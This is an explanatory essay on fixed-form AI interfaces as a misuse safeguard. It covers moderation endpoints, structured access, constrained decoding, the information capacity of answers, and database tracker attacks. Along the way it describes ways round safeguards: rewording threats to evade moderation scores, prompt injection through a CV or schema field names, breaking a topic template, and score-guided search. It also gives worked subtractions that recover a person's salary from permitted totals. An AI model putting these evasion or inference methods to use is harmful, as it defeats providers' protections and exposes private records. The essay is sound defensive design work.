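# Fixed-form query interfaces as a safeguard against misuse of AI

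## What a fixed-form interface is and what it is meant to prevent

A fixed-form interface to an AI model accepts only queries of a set form and returns only answers of a set form. A query is everything the user supplies in one request, such as a sentence, a photograph or a choice from a menu. An interface's query language is the full set of queries it accepts. The alternative is open chat, which is how most people know AI models. In open chat, the user may write anything and the model may answer in free prose, code or actions, such as running a program.

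A company that offers a capable model to the public cannot foresee every use of it, and some uses are harmful. If a fixed-form interface accepts only a photograph and returns only a name from a list, users cannot request most of the harmful things, but they also lose most of the useful ones. This approach is older than modern AI. Researchers have worked for about fifty years on statistical databases, which provide counts and averages over confidential records without releasing the records. Much of what is known about how such restrictions fail comes from that work.

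Many real interfaces combine fixed choices with free text. A form may have five menus and one field where the user can write anything, and that field can matter more than the menus.

### One task done both ways

Someone who runs a web forum may want to know whether a new post threatens another member. In open chat, the forum owner can paste in the post and ask. The model answers in prose, which may point to the worrying phrase or suggest a reply, and the owner can then ask for a warning letter to the poster. But the poster can use the same chat to ask for a version of the threat that is just as frightening and gets past moderators. Whether the model helps depends on its training and any filters the provider runs.

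OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a fixed-form version of this task that is in use. Other software sends text or an image to an endpoint, which is an address for receiving requests. The endpoint returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a yes or no for each of 13 categories of harmful content, and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence in each category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film is flagged and scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and less than 0.01 for every other category. The endpoint does not return text of any kind, so if the poster asks it to rewrite the threat, it only scores the request.

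The form restricts only the output, since the input is one large free-text slot. This limits what honest users can do, because the endpoint has no category for spam and seven of the 13 categories do not work on images. A hateful picture sent without text therefore scores zero for hate. The form also does not completely prevent misuse, since a patient poster can submit twenty wordings of a threat and keep the one with the lowest score.

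### Structured access

Fixed forms are a type of structured access, the broader policy of letting people use a model through an interaction the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) contrasts this policy with open-source release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves) for anyone to download. It also compares structured access to the service offered by laboratories that print DNA to order, which can screen each order before printing it.

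Use controls are one of the two kinds of developer control that Shevlane distinguishes. They govern who may use the system, for what purpose, and which capabilities it offers. Some are built into the software, and others are procedures around it. A developer who wants to keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could leave the model unchanged and refuse access to anyone who wants it for diagnosis.

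Controls on modification and reproduction protect the controls on use. A user who holds the weights can retrain the model until it has a capability the developer left out. With the training code and data, a user can repeat the training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour. So the developer keeps the weights and code private, defends its servers against theft, and may cap the number of queries so that nobody collects enough answers to train a copy.

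Both sorts of control work best when the model runs on the developer's own machines. Shevlane describes ways to protect a model that runs on the user's hardware, such as adding weights that leave performance unchanged but ruin it if anybody alters them, but he calls this an uphill struggle. Hosting also lets the developer withdraw the model or narrow what it does if it turns out to be doing serious damage. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this advantage with the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent.

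Fixed forms are one of many use controls within structured access. Shevlane's leading example, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, accepted free text, and OpenAI relied on approving applications and monitoring traffic. Because structured access also covers a good deal of open chat, an argument for it is not automatically an argument for fixed forms. The objection that it concentrates power in developers, however, applies to fixed forms too.

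Shevlane argues that developers can't simply publish the harmless part of a model and hold back the rest, because a model is "how-to" information, like a weapon's blueprint or a program's code. The same how-to knowledge serves many applications, some good and some bad, so it can't be divided the way facts can. A government, for example, can declare how many warheads it has and keep their locations secret. With how-to information there is, in Shevlane's phrase, "no sweet spot", because users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for any purpose.

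Shevlane illustrates this with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its developers worried that its output was often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing unless they found substitute code online, in which case they got the model's full output, including the offensive text. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. The smaller versions it shared first were worse at writing fake news, but also worse at nearly everything else. Shevlane also faults disclosure because information can't be taken back once it is out, and whoever receives it can pass it on.

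Two cases are illustrations and hardly a proof, but for published weights the reasoning is hard to fault. It also applies to answers in free prose, because once a user has a written procedure, the developer cannot recall it or control who reads it next. A hosted model that explains things on request therefore gives away how-to knowledge one answer at a time, even if its weights are never released. Unlike hosting alone, a fixed form can give users the result of applying some knowledge (this post scores 0.86) without giving them the knowledge itself. This distinction fails where the result is itself a recipe. If a system returned the design of a working poison, a strict output form would not make it safe.

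### A mathematics chatbot and a list of celebrities

Shevlane gives two examples of narrow use. In the first, a developer builds a chatbot on GPT-3 that answers only mathematics questions. OpenAI's documentation at the time discouraged open-ended chatbots but suggested that one confined to mathematics would probably be acceptable. The developer's program puts each user's question into a template after three worked examples: a question about the long side of a triangle, answered "the hypotenuse"; a question about the term for a whole number, answered "an integer"; and a question about the Democratic candidate in the 1996 US presidential election, answered with an apology that the chatbot only answers questions about mathematics. The template ends with a blank for the answer to the user's question. GPT-3 continues the text, and the program shows the continuation to the user.

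Shevlane describes it as a hope that the model will generalise from those examples, which is accurate because only the model's tendency to continue a pattern keeps the conversation on mathematics. The user's input and the model's output are both free text, and a user can disrupt the pattern, for instance by adding a few invented examples in which the chatbot answers questions about politics. OpenAI could monitor the prompts and might notice if a developer let the chatbot drift off topic. Under the definitions used here, though, this is open chat with a narrow instruction placed before the conversation.

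Google's celebrity recognition is much closer to a true fixed form. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, announced it as a tool for searching film and video. Google supplied a list of thousands of actors and athletes whose main work involves choosing to appear on television or in films. Customers could not add anyone to the list, even for private use, and a celebrity could ask Google for removal. According to Google Cloud's *Celebrity recognition* documentation, a customer submits an image and receives an identifier, a name and a box around the face for each match.

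Such a system cannot name someone outside the gallery that Google compiled, whatever the user sends, because it only compares faces with that gallery. The mathematics template has no limit that holds for every input. Google also required each customer to pass a manual review as an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, and to use the tool only on professionally produced material. Because of these additional restrictions, we cannot tell from this case how much misuse the gallery would have stopped by itself. Google Cloud shut the feature down in September 2025, so this can no longer be tested.

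### Structured transparency

Shevlane's idea of structured access developed alongside a related idea about data, called structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for any arrangement that enforces agreed standards about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Its simplest example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can signal that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. The paper divides the task into five parts and illustrates them with a letter. Input privacy is the envelope, which lets the post office carry the message without reading it. Output privacy means leaving out of the letter anything from which the reader could deduce what the writer wants to hide. Input verification is the signature, output verification is the unbroken wax seal, and flow governance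 is a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. Three problems make this hard in practice. A recipient can copy whatever arrives. Facts come in bundles, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman an address and full name along with the date of birth. And a third party brought in to prevent misuse sees everything and needs watching in turn. A fixed-form answer directly addresses the bundling problem, because the doorman learns only that the person is over 18. Shevlane says that structured transparency governs what somebody knows, while structured access also governs what they can do.

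### What can get out

Users may be able to get three things from an interface that its designer meant to withhold: private records, the model itself, and help with causing harm. These need separate treatment because the designer has to protect something different in each case, and the older work on databases is more useful for some than for others.

Private records are facts about particular people in the data behind the interface. A user can sometimes uncover them through an inference attack, which combines answers that were each allowed to work out protected information. Suppose a hospital database answers only questions about totals. A user asks for the total weight of the babies born in a city last month and gets 3,400,000 grams. The user then asks for the total excluding one street, where there was a single birth, and gets 3,397,200. Subtraction gives that baby's weight, 2,800 grams,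 although the database never answered a question about any one child. Trask and colleagues call this a failure of output privacy, and they point to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the answers, as the main technical remedy. The database literature applies almost directly here, because there is a definite record and an investigator can check whether an attacker recovered it.

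A user who sends enough queries can copy a model by training a second one on its answers. Shevlane calls this model stealing, and the broader term model extraction also covers learning the model's parameters. None of the interface's restrictions apply to a good copy. Database methods carry over less well to this problem. Differential privacy hides individual records but preserves general patterns, which are what someone copying a model wants.

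Help with harm is the hardest of the three to define. The user wants to learn or obtain something that makes it easier to hurt people, and much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. There is no table of forbidden rows to check an answer against. As with databases, a designer who examines each answer alone will miss what a series of answers reveals when combined. But the guarantees developed for databases mostly do not apply, because they protect one person's entry in a dataset, and a dangerous method is not such an entry.

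### How limiting the form differs from other safeguards

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts the usual protections by where they act. Refusal training acts on the model's behaviour. The developer trains the model on examples of declining harmful requests, but the model keeps the underlying capability, and users can reach it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. Training harder against these workarounds tends to make the model decline ordinary medical questions too.

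Filtering uses separate programs called classifiers to check the text going into and coming out of a model and block whatever looks dangerous. Because classifiers have to classify every message, the provider must trade off missing harmful requests against blocking harmless ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some of these classifiers fail when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spreads it over several accounts.

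Identity checks screen the person making the request. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, so a system that checks only the request will refuse some legitimate users and serve some malicious ones. Wybitul proposes matching a user's verified credentials, such as an institutional affiliation, to the risk category of the model's answer. Vetted access means that a provider gives a capability only to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

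A fixed form acts earlier than any of these. Before anyone uses the system, its designer decides which requests users can make and which answers they can get back. The system doesn't have to recognise a harmful request as it arrives, so clever wording gains an attacker little, at least outside the free-text slots. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes system safeguards, which stop someone who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, from access safeguards, which keep that person out. Google's celebrity tool used both a fixed form, which is a system safeguard, and vetting, which is an access safeguard.

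Fixed forms share some weaknesses with other safeguards. Wybitul's point applies to them as much as to filters, since a permitted query looks the same whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or a poisoner. A user can also get around a form by splitting a harmful task into innocent pieces, as long as the pieces fit the query language.

Narrowing an interface does not by itself make it safe, because the protection depends on which requests the form leaves out. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that easy interfaces increase misuse as well as use. One of their examples is deepfake applications, which put a purpose-built interface on an image generator and have been used to make sexual images of people, including minors, without consent. Such an interface may only take in a photograph and return a picture, so an abuser does not have to learn how to instruct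 the model.

### Fixed forms in late 2026

Most access to strong models is now through open chat or through agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users and introduces agents that take on continuing responsibilities. More than 35 million people a week use its ChatGPT Work and Codex products, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These figures cover only one company and do not measure the share of all queries that have a fixed form, but the shift toward open chat and agents is fairly clear. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people bring a broader range of tasks to ChatGPT over time, and an interface that fixes the range of tasks in advance suits these users poorly.

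Older fixed-form interfaces are also being shut down. Google's Video Intelligence API, which customers use to search footage for things like a city street or a railway crossing, is due to end on 14 September 2027. In its *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* notice, Google Cloud recommends moving to the general-purpose Gemini models.

Fixed-form interfaces are still used for some narrow tasks, as in OpenAI's moderation endpoint and AlphaFold Server, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In September 2026 OpenAI announced another, the Decisions API, in which its model Luna picks from preset options within a fraction of a second, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Developers probably want it more for its speed, and for answers their software can act on directly, than for protection against misuse.

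## Choosing what users may send and what they get back

Suppose a company wants to offer a service that triages software flaws, meaning it decides which ones to fix first. A programmer reports a flaw, and an AI model returns a severity label and a suggested fix. An attacker would also like to know which flaws are worst and how they work, so the company doesn't want to offer a chatbot that discusses flaws with anyone who asks. The company has to decide what a report may contain, what the model may return, how many reports a customer may send, whether the model remembers earlier reports, and whether it may use other software.

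### What the user sends

The most restrictive input is a menu. The programmer might pick a programming language, a type of flaw, and whether the program is reachable from the internet. With ten languages, fifty types of flaw and a yes or no for the last question, there are 1,000 possible queries. The company can run all of them before launch and read every answer, which is rarely possible with a less restrictive input. But everyone who picks the same options gets the same answer, so the company could publish the 1,000 answers as a table instead of hosting a model.

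Typed fields accept any value of one kind, such as a date or a version number. If the programmer can enter the exact version of a library, the service can report whether that version has a known flaw. Ordinary software can reject anything that isn't a version number before it reaches the model. A single eight-digit field allows 100 million values, so the company can no longer read every answer in advance, but it can still test a sample.

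Most flaws lie in the details of a particular program's code, so a useful service probably needs a template with a free-text slot where the programmer can paste the code or an error message. Users can also enter requests unrelated to triage in that slot. A length limit and a check that rejects anything other than program code both help, but neither restricts users to a fixed list of inputs.

Database designers had a similar problem with SQL, the language that many programs use to query databases. Attackers typed SQL commands into web forms, and the databases ran them. As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a blog post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, parameterised queries solve this by keeping the command separate from the user's text, so that the database never treats the text as a command. This solution does not work for language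 models, because a model receives the provider's instructions and the user's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between them. A job applicant can therefore hide an instruction in a CV and influence a model that scores CVs for a recruiter. David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent such attacks fully.

Some services also let the user supply a schema, a machine-readable description of the answer's fields and the values each may hold. Users have abused both free-text slots and user-supplied schemas to get around an interface's restrictions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that the model writes each field's name before its value, so the name influences the value. The triage company should therefore write the schema itself, including the field names. Customers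 who need a different layout can convert the answers afterwards with ordinary code.

### What comes back

A label such as "critical" or "low" is easy to check and can't contain instructions for an attack. But the programmer doesn't learn why the flaw is critical, and a team with 300 critical flaws still doesn't know where to start. A number from 0 to 999 would let the team rank them. However, someone trying to improve a candidate step by step also needs fine differences between scores, so the company has a reason to round the scores.

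A structured record combines several fields, and it limits the user only as much as its least restricted field. If the suggested fix is a text field, the model can write anything there. The company could instead offer a menu of fixes, such as updating a library or checking the length of an input. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide allows up to 1,000 menu values in one schema, enough for 16 severity labels and 984 fixes. The programmer would still have to write the code. A ready-made patch saves much more work, but it also shows an attacker exactly where the flaw was.

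Prose is the most helpful output for a confused programmer because the model can explain its reasoning or ask for a missing detail, but it is also the hardest to check. A sensible compromise for this service might be to give everyone labels and fixes from a catalogue, and to give patches only to people who have shown that they maintain the software.

### Queries, memory and tools

A cap on queries slows down anyone who wants to copy the model or try thousands of variations on a question, but it also slows down the best customers. A software company with a backlog of 20,000 reports may want to send them all in one night, while an attacker may need only a few dozen answers and can open several accounts. The triage company could set a low default cap and raise it for customers it has checked. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar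 arrangement for dangerous capabilities in general. Developers would limit these capabilities to vetted groups and uses, and could further restrict users who often set off safety monitors.

If the model remembers earlier queries, a programmer can report that a fix broke something and ask for another. Memory also lets a user work up to a request gradually, with each message relying on the ones before. Without memory, every query has to fit the form on its own, and the company can learn more from its tests because answers don't depend on earlier queries. The company can still keep its own log. David C recommends recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all input and output, and notes that failed tool calls may reveal an attacker early in refining an attack.

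Tools matter most when they can change something. The triage model might look up known flaws in a public database, run the submitted code, or apply its fix directly to the customer's software. David C advises designers to assume that anyone who can confuse the model can do whatever its tools can do. He passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. A service that reads bug reports from strangers should therefore not be able to change the code. Public database lookups are fairly harmless, since the stranger could do them anyway. Running the submitted code is a harder case, because a test that confirms a flaw for the maintainer can also show an attacker that an attack works.

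### Three ways to enforce the form

The company could check every input and output against a schema, wrap a general model in a template of instructions, or use a model that can do only the one task.

A schema check is ordinary software that rejects a report with a missing version number or an answer with an unlisted label, however the user words the request. The company can check each answer after the model writes it and ask for another if it fails, or it can prevent invalid answers while the model is writing. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the second approach. With it, a version of GPT-4o matched complex schemas 100% of the time in OpenAI's tests, while an older GPT-4 model did so less than 40% of the time. The restriction does not explain the whole gap, because these were different models and OpenAI had also trained the newer one to understand schemas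 better.

Wrapping a general model in a template is cheaper and more flexible. The developer writes instructions that describe the task and what to refuse, much as in the GPT-3 mathematics template. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such instructions. They set up 21 assistants, each with a defined job and rules about what it could discuss, and ran them on 20 open-weight models. They asked the assistants 3,351 off-topic exam questions, first plainly and then in a version another model had rewritten to look relevant to the assistant's job. They report that, on average, the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 71% of the disguised ones.

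Results varied widely around these averages. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model refused 99% of the plain questions but only 29% of the disguised ones, and Llama-3.3 refused 4% of the disguised ones. A Mistral model refused 76%, but it also refused more than a quarter of the legitimate questions. Adding a prompt that pointed the model back to its instructions raised Llama-3.3's overall score by 41%. The off-topic questions were harmless, so the test measured whether a model stays on its task, not whether it helps with serious harm. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a template that lets through most disguised requests can't be the main barrier to misuse.

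Training can narrow a model more firmly than instructions alone. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared prompting with several kinds of training. They found that developers can limit a model to chosen topics and that applying methods one after another often combines their benefits. Developers can also add a gate that rejects requests outside the domain. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) proposes such a gate but warns that it can wrongly reject requests from some groups of users more often than others and can also let out-of-scope requests through. Both training and gating still depend on a model judging the request correctly.

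A model that can do only the one task does not need to make that judgement. The company could train a classifier on old bug reports, with 16 possible outputs and no ability to write text. If a user asked it for an attack, it would still return one of the 16 labels, just as OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores whatever text it receives. A general model behind a strict schema can give the same guarantee about its output. But if somebody steals the model or finds a bug in the schema check, the general model still has all its other abilities, while the classifier has none. The classifier does need a large set of labelled examples, and it will probably perform poorly on kinds of flaw it has never seen.

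A classifier seems the better choice for the severity label. It can't write patches, so the company needs a general model for those, with a schema around it and the instructions in a template as an extra layer.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding is the usual way to prevent invalid answers while a language model is writing. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

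Constrained decoding adds a check before the software picks each token. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, a separate program works out which tokens could be added to the text so far without breaking the rules. It returns a mask, a list with a one or a zero for each token. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, rescales the rest to add up to one, and picks from those. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives an example in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. After an opening brace, the next token can only be a quotation mark, which starts a field name, or a closing brace, which ends an empty record.

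Suppose the triage model has reached the severity field and may choose from four labels. Before masking, it gives "high" a probability of 0.30, "low" 0.10, and "medium" and "critical" 0.05 each. The other 0.50 is spread over words such as "The" that would start a sentence. The mask removes those words, and the software divides each remaining probability by their sum, 0.50. This raises "high" to 0.60, "low" to 0.20, and the other two to 0.10 each. In general, an allowed token v with original probability p(v) gets p(v)/Z, where Z is the total original probability of all the allowed tokens.

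The answer will have the right form because the software can't pick a forbidden token at any step, but the answer's content still depends on the model's probabilities. If the flaw is actually critical, the model in this example will choose a wrong label nine times out of ten, and each wrong answer will pass the schema check. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this "wrong answer, valid schema". *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that an answer can match its schema and be false.

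Forcing the model to choose a label can hide a problem. If someone submits a soup recipe as a bug report, the four labels might have a combined probability of only 0.001, but rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 makes the choice look normal. OpenAI warns that input unrelated to the schema can lead the model to invent values, and suggests telling the model how to respond then. The triage service should have a "cannot rate" label.

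Masking does not seem to make models less accurate in general. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that it can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is allowed. In the triage example, if "high" is correct, its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60, because masking divides it by a number no greater than one. If the correct answer isn't allowed, its probability falls to zero.

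Their experiments with eleven open models support this. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters. With the same prompt and reasoning, the mask raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 62.9% to 68.7%. The largest gain that Nguyen and colleagues attribute to ruling out invalid answers was 17.4%. Models often performed worse when they had to reason inside a JSON record, but the researchers attribute this mostly to the prompt and the required format rather than to the mask. *The Constraint Tax*, however, warns that keeping to a rigid format can take up a good part of the ability of models with fewer than three billion parameters.

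A designer can avoid most of this cost by letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final answer. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation says that its Claude models work this way, with the grammar (the set of rules behind the mask) not applied to the model's thinking. If the constraint is meant to prevent misuse, the company also has to hide the thinking from the user, who will otherwise see the prose it meant to withhold.

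The schema has other gaps. According to Anthropic, a refusal overrides the schema, an answer that reaches the length limit may be cut off, and menu values may come back with different capitalization. The schema also can't directly set a maximum length for a text field or a range for a number, although OpenAI's version does support number ranges. These gaps are minor nuisances for most developers, but a company that relies on the form for protection should have ordinary software check the finished answer and replace anything unexpected with a fixed error code.

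Designers can move some content into the form if they can list the valid options. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that refer to things that don't exist when they write code. In one test, where the model could write any column name in a database query, all 90 queries named a column that wasn't in the database. The paper's system builds the mask from the names that exist at that moment, so the model can't invent one. The share of database queries that gave the expected result rose from 76% to 100%, and the system ran 10.6% to 17.8% slower than a standard constrained decoder. The triage service could use the same idea to recommend only real versions of real libraries, though it could still recommend the wrong one.

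### How much an answer can carry

The form of an answer limits how much information it can carry. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a label chosen from a set of 16 carries at most 4 bits. A user who sends 1,000 queries receives one of 16^1,000, or 2^4,000, possible series of labels. The whole series carries at most 4,000 bits, even if the user chooses each query after seeing the previous answer.

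A free-text reply can carry far more information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. A 500-token reply can therefore carry about 8,300 bits, more than twice as much as the 1,000 labels together. The table applies the same calculation to possible answers from the triage service.

| Answer | Most bits per answer | Most bits in 1,000 answers |
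|---|---:|---:|
| One of 16 labels | 4 | 4,000 |
| A score from 0 to 999 | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| One of 16 labels and one of 256 catalogue fixes | 12 | 12,000 |
| A patch of 200 tokens | about 3,300 | about 3.3 million |
| Prose of 500 tokens | about 8,300 | about 8.3 million |

These are upper limits. Ordinary prose carries much less than 8,300 bits per 500 tokens, because a reader can guess many of the words from the ones before. The limit for fixed answers includes only those the designer planned for. If the service can also refuse, there are 17 possible answers instead of 16, and the limit for 1,000 queries rises from 4,000 bits to about 4,087. That increase hardly matters, but if refusals came with written explanations, users would be receiving prose again. The time a reply takes can also carry information.

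Zhang and colleagues use a similar sum to measure how much freedom a mask leaves the model. They add up the logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step, so fixed text adds zero bits and an unrestricted token adds 16.6 bits in this example. When their mask allowed any variable name in one program, the model had 32,451 options for the first token, or about 15 bits. A designer could run this calculation for each field to see which one needs attention. In a record with one of 16 labels and a 200-token patch, the patch accounts for more than 99.8% of the capacity.

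Unlike the remedy for SQL injection, the limit applies to AI models just as it does to databases, because it depends only on how many different answers are possible. It is most useful for protecting something large. If the triage company's model or its customers' code takes up billions of bits, 4,000 bits can't reveal much of it. But 4,000 bits can hold about 500 characters of plain text, which is more than enough for a password or a home address.

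In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) had earlier discussed limiting the outputs of an "oracle", a very capable AI that only answers questions. They worried that the AI itself would manipulate the people reading its answers, whereas a fixed-form interface against misuse is meant to restrain the people asking.

### Why a few bits can be enough

The number of bits in an answer does not measure how much harm it can do, because the user may already have almost everything else they need. Suppose a programmer has 1,024 candidate patches and wants the best one. Writing out a 200-token patch could take 3,300 bits, but pointing to one of the 1,024 takes only 10. Likewise, an attacker with a list of known flaws may need the triage service only to label a few of them "critical".

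Scores are even more useful to a user who can change a candidate and ask again. Suppose the company adds a service that rates the risk of a server's configuration from 0 to 999. An administrator has 20 settings to choose, with eight options for each, which makes 8 to the power of 20 configurations. That is more than a billion billion, too many to try. But the administrator can rate one configuration, try the seven other options for the first setting, keep the best, and move on to the next setting. This takes 1 + 20 × 7 = 141 queries. If each setting affects the risk independently and the score is fine enough to show every improvement, the result is the safest possible configuration.

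The 141 scores carry at most about 1,400 bits, around a sixth of what one 500-token reply can carry. The service never writes a configuration or explains what makes one safe. But someone who wanted an unsafe configuration could follow the same steps and keep the changes that made the score worse. The forum poster who tries twenty wordings of a threat is doing a smaller version of this search.

Real settings often interact, so the search would usually take more queries and might stop at a good configuration instead of the best. Coarser answers also make the search harder, because with only four labels, most single changes would leave the label the same and the administrator would learn little from them. But they also make the service worse for honest administrators, who want to know whether a small change helped. To stop this search, a cap on queries would have to be below 141, which many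 legitimate customers would exceed in a day.

A company that offers a scoring service therefore needs to consider what the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates would be and whether a stranger should be able to find them. Finding a well-secured server is harmless. If the best-scoring candidate would itself be dangerous, limiting the form of the output gives little protection, and the company would do better to restrict which candidates users can submit. The triage service could, for instance, rate only code from projects that the customer maintains.

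## Recovering private records through permitted queries

One person's salary or diagnosis takes up only a few bits, so limiting the information in each answer does little to protect it. Operators of statistical databases usually refused questions about very small groups instead, but researchers showed in the 1970s that this doesn't work either.

### One salary from two totals

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) uses an invented university college with 12 employees, five of them women, and an annual payroll of $194,000.

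| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

A user can describe any group and ask how many people are in it or what they earn in total, but can't ask for a named person's record. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so if the database answers every query, the user can get her salary by asking for the total pay of female computer science professors.

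Suppose the database rejects queries about fewer than two people. A user can still ask for the total pay of all 12 employees, $194,000, and then for the total without female computer science professors, $179,000. Dodd is the only female computer science professor, so the $15,000 difference is her pay. To prevent this, the database must also reject queries that leave out fewer than two people, which limits it to groups of 2 to 10.

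The user then asks about the women. All five earn $90,000 together, and the four who aren't computer science professors earn $75,000, so the difference is again $15,000. The user also asks for the two head counts, which confirm that the difference is one person's earnings.

A higher minimum doesn't help much. If the database answers only about groups of five to seven, it will refuse the query about four women, but the user can add the college's two male statisticians to both groups. The seven people earn $128,000 in total, and the six without Dodd earn $113,000. The statisticians' pay cancels out when the user subtracts, leaving Dodd's pay of $15,000. The higher minimum also prevents honest users from asking directly for the average pay in mathematics, which has four employees, or in statistics, which has three.

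### A tracker that works for everybody

The attack on Dodd needs two groups chosen to fit Dodd. Denning and colleagues also found a method, the general tracker, that uses the same group to target anyone in the database.

Suppose a company has 100 employees and its database answers only queries about groups of 10 to 90 people. A user wants to know what the company's only lawyer earns. The user picks any group of 20 to 80 people as a tracker, such as the 40 who work in Boston, and sends four permitted queries.

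| Query | People | Total pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Works in Boston | 40 | $2,400,000 |
| Does not work in Boston | 60 | $3,300,000 |
| Works in Boston or is the lawyer | 41 | $2,490,000 |
| Does not work in Boston or is the lawyer | 60 | $3,300,000 |

The first two answers add up to $5,700,000, the whole payroll. The last two add up to $5,790,000, because they count the lawyer twice and everyone else once. The difference, $90,000, is the lawyer's pay. The user doesn't need to know that the lawyer works outside Boston. If the lawyer worked in Boston, the last two groups would have 40 and 61 people, and the subtraction would still give the lawyer's pay.

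In general, if q(X) is the total for group X, C is the forbidden group and T is the tracker, then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The tracker needs 20 to 80 members so that all four queries stay within the limits. A group too small to ask about has at most nine members, so adding it to a tracker of 80 gives at most 89. The people outside the tracker must also number no more than 80, so the tracker needs at least 20 members. If the forbidden group has more than 90 members, the user can find the total for the few people it leaves out and subtract that from the payroll.

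The user has to ask about the tracker and the people outside it only once. Each further salary takes two more queries, so if every employee has a unique description, 202 queries reveal the whole payroll.

Trackers are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues cite Jan Schlörer's calculation that often more than 99% of the possible groups would work as trackers if the values in each category were equally common. Schlörer also found that ten characteristics were enough to tell apart 98% of the records in one medical database. Such variety makes a database useful for research, but it also makes people easier to single out. Setting the minimum group size above a quarter of the records rules out a general tracker, but a pair of groups, one inside the other, can serve the same purpose until the minimum exceeds a third.

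The designer of a fixed form might instead simplify the query language. If the company removes "or", the user can't ask for people who work in Boston or are the lawyer. But the user can still ask for people who don't work in Boston and aren't the lawyer. These 59 people earn $3,210,000, and subtracting that from the payroll gives $2,490,000, the total the blocked query would have returned. For this reason, Denning and colleagues did not think limiting the formulas was very promising.

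One suggested safeguard is to divide the records into fixed blocks and answer only questions about whole blocks. If the company put its employees into ten blocks of ten, a user could not work out the total for any group smaller than a block. This is effectively a menu, and it protects individuals because no two permitted groups differ by one person. But the company could not answer most of the questions that people want to ask, and it would lose the protection if it later published totals for a second set of blocks that overlapped the first.

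### How much error stops an attacker

Trackers need exact answers. If the company adds a random error of up to $50,000 to each total, a user who combines four totals can be wrong by up to $200,000, which hides the lawyer's salary. But an attacker who can ask many more questions may still be able to work out the salary.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how large the errors in a database's answers must be to protect the private records in it. In their model, the database holds one secret yes-or-no fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a disease. The attacker chooses a group and asks how many of its members have the disease, and the database's answer may be off by up to E people. Their attack is a reconstruction, an inference attack that recovers most of a private dataset from statistics about it.

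If the attacker can ask about every possible group, the attack works even when the answers are off by up to E, where E is a small fraction of the number of people, n. The attacker finds any list of patients that fits all the answers, and that list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

To see why, suppose the attacker's list misses 30 people who have the disease. One of the possible groups contains exactly those 30 people. The true count for that group is 30, the count from the list is zero, and no answer can be within 10 of both, so the attacker would have rejected the list. A list that fits every answer can miss at most 20 patients and wrongly include at most 20 healthy people.

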